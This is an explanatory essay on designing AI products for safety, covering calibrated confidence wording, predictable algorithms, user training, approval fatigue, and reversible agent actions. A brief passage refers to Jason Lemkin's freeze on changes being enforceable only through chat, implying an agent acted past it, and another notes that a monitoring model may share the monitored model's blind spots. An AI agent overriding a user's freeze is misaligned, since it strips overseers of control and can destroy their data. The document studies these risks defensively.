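MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* repeats a railway example from Leveson. In one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 workers died and 170,000 were disabled while coupling trains. Managers blamed worker error until the government outlawed coupling by hand. In her book, Leveson makes the same complaint about hospitals, where staff had for decades occasionally connected feeding tubes to patients' veins. Incompatible connectors would make the mistake physically impossible, but manufacturers had not adopted them when she wrote.

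Guards also have weaknesses. The lecture notes *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006) distinguish passive safeguards, which protect people just by being there, from active ones, which must detect a danger and respond to it. A railway signal that drops to "stop" when its cable breaks is passive, and so is a chatbot's lack of access to prescription records. The filter is active, so it protects only the customers whose questions it recognises. Passive safeguards are more reliable, but they restrict the designer more and are not always feasible.

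According to the notes, a monitor may also rest on the same wrong assumption as the system it monitors. If the pharmacy's designers assume that people asking about doses will use the word "dose", their filter will miss "can I take two of these?" A second language model that checks the first may misread the same questions, particularly if the two had similar training. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that the most effective measures remove hazards or make them much less likely by means other than redundancy, such as reducing unnecessary complexity.

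Every redesign leaves some risk, though, and nobody can restrict a general-purpose assistant to questions about stock. Its users have to judge when to rely on it, so the quality of the information they get matters a good deal.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The probability a language model assigns to its answer is often a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much users lose as a result in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 Americans the answers and explanations of three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

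The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how well people's confidence matches the model's accuracy and how well the model's own confidence does. To calculate it, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m\right|$$

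Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group *m*, *N* is the total, and the result is the expected calibration error. If people are 90% sure of the answers in a group but only 60% are right, that group's error is 30 percentage points. People's calibration error was much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions it came mostly from overconfidence.

The discrimination gap concerns whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Its measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin:

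| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to spread the models' confidence evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that does better on everyday questions would naturally overestimate its accuracy on these. That doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because people who expect too much of every answer could still rate the right ones higher.

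In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. Both gaps were narrower in these cases than with the models' ordinary explanations. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, quotes Steyvers on the disconnect between "what LLMs know and what people think they know" and reports his view that developers can train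 chatbots to close it. The experiment makes that plausible but did not test it, because it was a simulation from existing data and nobody used a chatbot that chose its wording in this way.

Better judgement also did not change participants' overall accuracy, because those who knew that an answer was doubtful had no better one to give. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matched wording is therefore most useful where the user has another source of help, such as a doctor to phone, and only needs to know when to turn to it.

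The wording also can't be more reliable than the model's confidence, and both models were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. That confidence applies only to the question as the user typed it. When the customer on warfarin asks for the standard dose of ibuprofen, the chatbot can be rightly confident about what the leaflet recommends, but saying "I am sure" would make its answer more dangerous.

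Developers may have a reason to resist more honest wording. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models sound too sure partly because training rewards the answers people prefer, and people prefer long, detailed ones. If so, honest wording will reduce user approval somewhat, much as removing sycophancy does.

### When people can predict an algorithm

Wording helps people judge one answer at a time. A user with a good mental model can go further and predict what a system will do before using it. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can do this if the algorithm's rule meets three criteria:

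| Criterion | Meaning | A rule that failed only this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea comes readily to mind | Rank posts by how many of their punctuation marks are commas |
| Compact | People can hold it as a single idea | Rank by likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views |
| Aligned | People and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way | Rank by likes, with random noise added |

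The researchers tested 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media, with about 50 people for each. Participants saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, without any description of its rule. They then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher, first practising with feedback and then without it.

Participants correctly predicted the rankings of the five algorithms that met all three criteria 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the other twenty and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the others. Two of the five used GPT-4o to rate how well written or how factual a post was. Participants predicted these two far better than a ranking by number of commas, so an internally complex system can still be predictable.

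Participants also described the rule they thought the algorithm followed. According to the paper, 61% of those with the five favourable algorithms had a mental model that largely or completely matched the real rule, against less than 1% of the others. The paper also gives the number of matches as 125, which would be nearer 50% in five groups of about 50, but either figure is far above the rate for the other algorithms.

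Participants had more trouble finding the rule than applying it. Those whose description matched it completely predicted 97.5% of the rankings, while those who had it completely wrong predicted 55%. Many relied on whatever was prominent on the screen. Among those whose algorithm did not use likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% thought it did.

A wrong mental model sometimes worked. One participant put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, because length happened to correlate with the real rule in this collection. The shortcut would fail on posts without that correlation.

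Popowski and colleagues describe their criteria as necessary and sufficient, but one experiment can't establish that. They chose algorithms that clearly met or failed each criterion, and some of these were contrived. The third criterion also comes close to assuming the result, since people who apply an idea just as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm's behavior correctly. The more informative finding is that an exact, consistent rule is of little use to people who never think of it. Nobody told the participants the rule, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done with a one-sentence explanation.

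The findings carry over to a language model when it has one narrow job, such as labeling posts as political, because most people could predict what it will do. The findings apply much less well to a general-purpose chatbot, which follows no single rule that a user could discover. Its answers can also vary from one attempt to the next, which is like adding noise to the ranking, whereas the algorithms in the experiment stayed the same throughout. Popowski and colleagues point out that predicting what an algorithm will do is different from predicting its errors, which often requires some knowledge of how it works inside. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache can easily predict that it will give advice, but they need to know whether the advice will be wrong.

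A deployer can still use the criteria to design a product. "It answers questions about stock and opening hours, and a pharmacist answers everything about medicines" is familiar and fits in one sentence. It meets the third criterion only if the chatbot reliably refers medicine questions to the pharmacist, including easy ones it could have answered correctly. Popowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which people worked better with a model whose mistakes followed a consistent, understandable pattern, even if it made more of them. So it may be worth giving up some correct answers for a boundary that customers can remember.

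Presentation can help at the margin, as when Dreyfuss and Raux made an AI look less human and fewer people handed it everything.

### Training and warnings

Teaching users how the system behaves can help correct their mental model of it. They learn something from feedback, but in the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues the benefit soon tapered off.

The practice questions in the ranking experiment show why feedback may stop helping. More than 50 participants started with a simple theory and added features to it after getting some questions wrong. One began with the time of posting, added replies, retweets and likes, and then wondered about political content. People with such theories rarely specified how the features combined, so almost any ranking could fit. They learned that their first theory was wrong but got no closer to the right one, and Popowski and colleagues found that some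 were too confident in their expanded theories.

More detail about a model does not always help people understand it. Popowski and colleagues cite a study in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at predicting it. Explanations can also reinforce a mistake. For *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations*, Benk, Weibel and Ferrario (2022) interviewed five employees of a Swiss insurance company who used an AI system to classify claims. Four thought it looked for keywords, although it analysed the whole text. The researchers warn that a common type of explanation, which highlights the words that most influenced a result, could strengthen this belief.

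Even successful training may not change what people do. In the Tempe crash, the operator's problem was attention, whereas a course mainly addresses knowledge. For a consumer chatbot, a short introduction that shows people how it fails might help more than a list of limitations. Leveson recommends giving operators safe ways to experiment with an automated system. Neither she nor the studies above compared such an introduction with ordinary instructions, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

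Warnings cost less than training but lose their effect more easily. In lecture notes, Leveson advises against signals that appear too often or stay on too long, because people become insensitive to them. Users also have a statistical reason to ignore a permanent warning, which is that it can't help them decide which answers to check. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and every answer carries the same warning, an answer with a warning is still wrong 5% of the time. If the warning instead appeared on only 10% of answers, and those included 60% of the errors, an answer with a warning would be wrong 30% of the time and an answer without one about 2% of the time.

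Steyvers and colleagues tested a selective warning of this kind, the wording "I am not sure", and people responded to it. But each participant saw only 40 questions, and the task was to judge the answers. Someone who uses a chatbot all day for other work may stop noticing even a selective warning, or do just enough to dismiss it, as the Williston driver did.

### Correcting the designer's model

Designers learn most about users by watching them work. Benk and colleagues observed each of the five insurance employees for about 20 minutes before interviewing them. Some staff put a keyword before the description of the claim, and one thought the system got confused "when one writes too much". Usage logs would have recorded the odd phrasing but not the belief behind it. A designer who saw only the logs might have concluded that claims staff write badly.

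This habit matters beyond the claim in question because, if the company later trains a new model on these texts, the training data will contain language that staff adapted to their mistaken idea of the system. Benk and colleagues did not measure whether the keywords made the classification better or worse, and a sample of five people at one company is too small to establish how common such habits are. But twenty minutes with each person was enough to uncover a mistaken belief that nearly all of them shared.

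Designers can observe users only once there is something to use, but they can find some wrong assumptions earlier by involving the people who will work with the system, as the team behind the mammography robot did. People who help to design a system soon know too much about it to stand in for ordinary users, so developers still need to test it on people who have never seen it. For systems that affect people who never use them, Dobbe wants those people to take part in audits as well.

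The third source is what goes wrong after launch. Dobbe describes audits, accident investigations and reporting systems as feedback for the design, so their results should change the system's safety constraints. If the pharmacy chain learns that its chatbot gave the standard dose to a customer on warfarin, correcting that one answer achieves little. The chain should also add the case to its tests, ask what else customers think the chatbot can see, and find out why the original analysis missed it. Anthropic did part of this when it turned its 2026 cybersecurity incidents into a test for later models.

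These measures work only if people report problems. Dobbe writes that people often don't because the reporting system is confusing, nothing happens afterwards, or they fear that somebody will use the report against them. He draws on Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, who recommends handling such reports separately from performance reviews and giving people a way to appeal. This matters particularly when staff use AI systems in ways their employer did not approve. An employee who would have to admit to a forbidden use to report a dangerous answer will probably keep quiet, and the designers will go on believing that nobody uses the system that way.

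### Mistakes that users can catch and undo

Some false beliefs will survive these measures, so the system should also give people a chance to recover. Leveson offers three design principles, drawn from aircraft and industrial plants, for systems that people control together with automation. A hypothetical AI agent shows how they might apply.

An office worker asks an AI agent to remove duplicates from a list of 8,000 customers. The worker means people who appear twice, but the agent treats any two entries with the same postal address as duplicates, so it would delete spouses and flatmates. The difference goes unnoticed because both use the word "duplicates".

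Incremental control means taking a critical action in small steps, with feedback after each one. Leveson's example is the sequence of arming, aiming and firing a weapon. The agent could first show a preview of the 640 entries it plans to delete, a surprisingly large number that might make the worker look more closely. It could then delete 20 and wait for approval. If those 20 included two people with different first names, the worker would see what the agent means by "duplicate" after losing only 20 entries rather than 640.

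The preview has to be a list that the database software produces directly from the planned command, because this gives the worker evidence independent of the agent. If the agent writes a summary instead, such as "640 duplicate customers found", it repeats its own mistake in reassuring language. An approval given at nine in the morning may also no longer be valid at three in the afternoon if colleagues have changed the customer list in between. Leveson advises that if a step in a sequence is delayed, the system should inform the operator or cancel the whole sequence.

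Error tolerance means that people can see and reverse a mistake before it does unacceptable harm. The agent could move entries to an archive for 30 days instead of deleting them. But if the company next writes to its customers in three months, it will notice the missing names two months after the archive has been emptied. The period for undoing an action should therefore depend on how long people take to notice a mistake. Some actions, such as sending an email or disclosing a medical record, can't really be undone, so the system can only delay them or ask first.

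Dobbe summarizes the remaining principle, redundant paths, as the requirement that no single error should be able to prevent the operator from keeping the system safe. If the only way to stop the agent is to type "stop" in the chat, the worker depends on the agent to interpret and obey the message. A button outside the chat that cuts off the agent's access to the database provides a second path, and a backup that the agent cannot alter provides a third. Jason Lemkin had only the first path to enforce his freeze on changes. Leveson adds that stopping an unsafe action should take a single keystroke, because people in an emergency should not have to work out how to do it.

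Approval requests lose their effect with repetition, as warnings do. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 500 would do harm. The worker then sees a harmful request about once every twelve or thirteen working days, after hundreds of harmless ones. By then, clicking "approve" may have become automatic. Leveson also describes plan continuation, the tendency to stick with a plan after circumstances have changed. Early signs that a plan is right are usually strong, while later signs that it has gone wrong tend to be weak and ambiguous, so a worker who has approved nine sensible steps will find it harder to reject a bad tenth one.

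An agent should probably ask for permission seldom, and mainly before actions that are hard to reverse. It could freely read files and prepare drafts, and ask only before it deletes, pays or sends something. Reversible actions then need good feedback rather than permission. Leveson reports that pilots usually check the effects of their own actions but may not notice what the automation does on its own. An agent that acts without a direct request should therefore make its actions more visible than one that carries out a command.

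### What restrictions cost

Every restriction depends on the designer's model of what people need, and that model may be wrong. Leveson writes that operators have avoided many accidents by improvising with equipment in ways its designers had not planned. She therefore warns against preventing errors so thoroughly that people cannot step in when the designers' assumptions are wrong.

Unplanned uses can be valuable in ordinary work too. People usually use explanation methods to check a model, but some data scientists at the Swiss insurer used one to find out which factors interacted in a complex model they had built. They then added those interactions to a simpler model that they could justify to colleagues. A tool that allowed explanations only for checking would have prevented this. Benk and colleagues call unexpected use a double-edged sword because it can lead to misuse but can also reveal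 possibilities that designers missed.

The confidence threshold worked out earlier can help a deployer decide what to block. If a chatbot answers one kind of unplanned question correctly 95% of the time, those questions are worth allowing if a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer about whether to keep a skin cream in the fridge probably does less harm than that, but a wrong answer about combining medicines could do far more. A pharmacy that blocked every question about its products would therefore block some that are probably worth allowing.

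The calculation assumes that blocked customers do without an answer, but some will ask a general-purpose chatbot that has no information about the pharmacy, and others will guess. If the restriction offers something better, such as a pharmacist who answers the phone, customers lose less and have less reason to find a way round it. Leveson's lecture notes make a related point about machinery, that the more easily people can get back to work after a safety system stops them, the less likely they are to disable it.

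### When updates outdate what users know

An update can undo the effect of good training, because people rely on what they have learned. Leveson describes Airbus A320 pilots who no longer scanned all their instruments in a fixed pattern. They looked where they expected the automation to change something, and could neglect the other readings for a long time. This saves effort while the automation is consistent, but makes unexpected behaviour easy to miss.

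Experienced pilots in a simulator study also did not know about one of the automation's side effects. If they changed the runway after entering the data for their approach, the system, as designed, deleted the height and speed limits they had already set. An update to an AI agent can create the same kind of problem. If "remove" used to archive old entries and now deletes them, a worker who learned last month that it was harmless is more likely to delete entries by mistake because of that experience.

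In her notes, Leveson calls for a new safety analysis of every change and a record of why the designers made each choice. Without that record, an engineer may remove the archive to save storage, unaware that it was there so that mistakes could be undone. A useful announcement to users would begin with what they should now do differently, since "improved data handling" gives the worker no reason to be careful. A deployer can also delay an update until its staff have tried the new version, if the developer keeps the old one running.

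Popowski and colleagues suggest testing whether people can predict an algorithm's behavior before launching it, and developers could run the same test before releasing an update. They would ask experienced users what the system will do with each of a set of requests, then compare the predictions with what the old and new versions do. If users correctly predicted 85% of the old version's actions but only 70% of the new version's, the developer would have good reason to explain the change or postpone the update, even if the new version scored higher on every other test.
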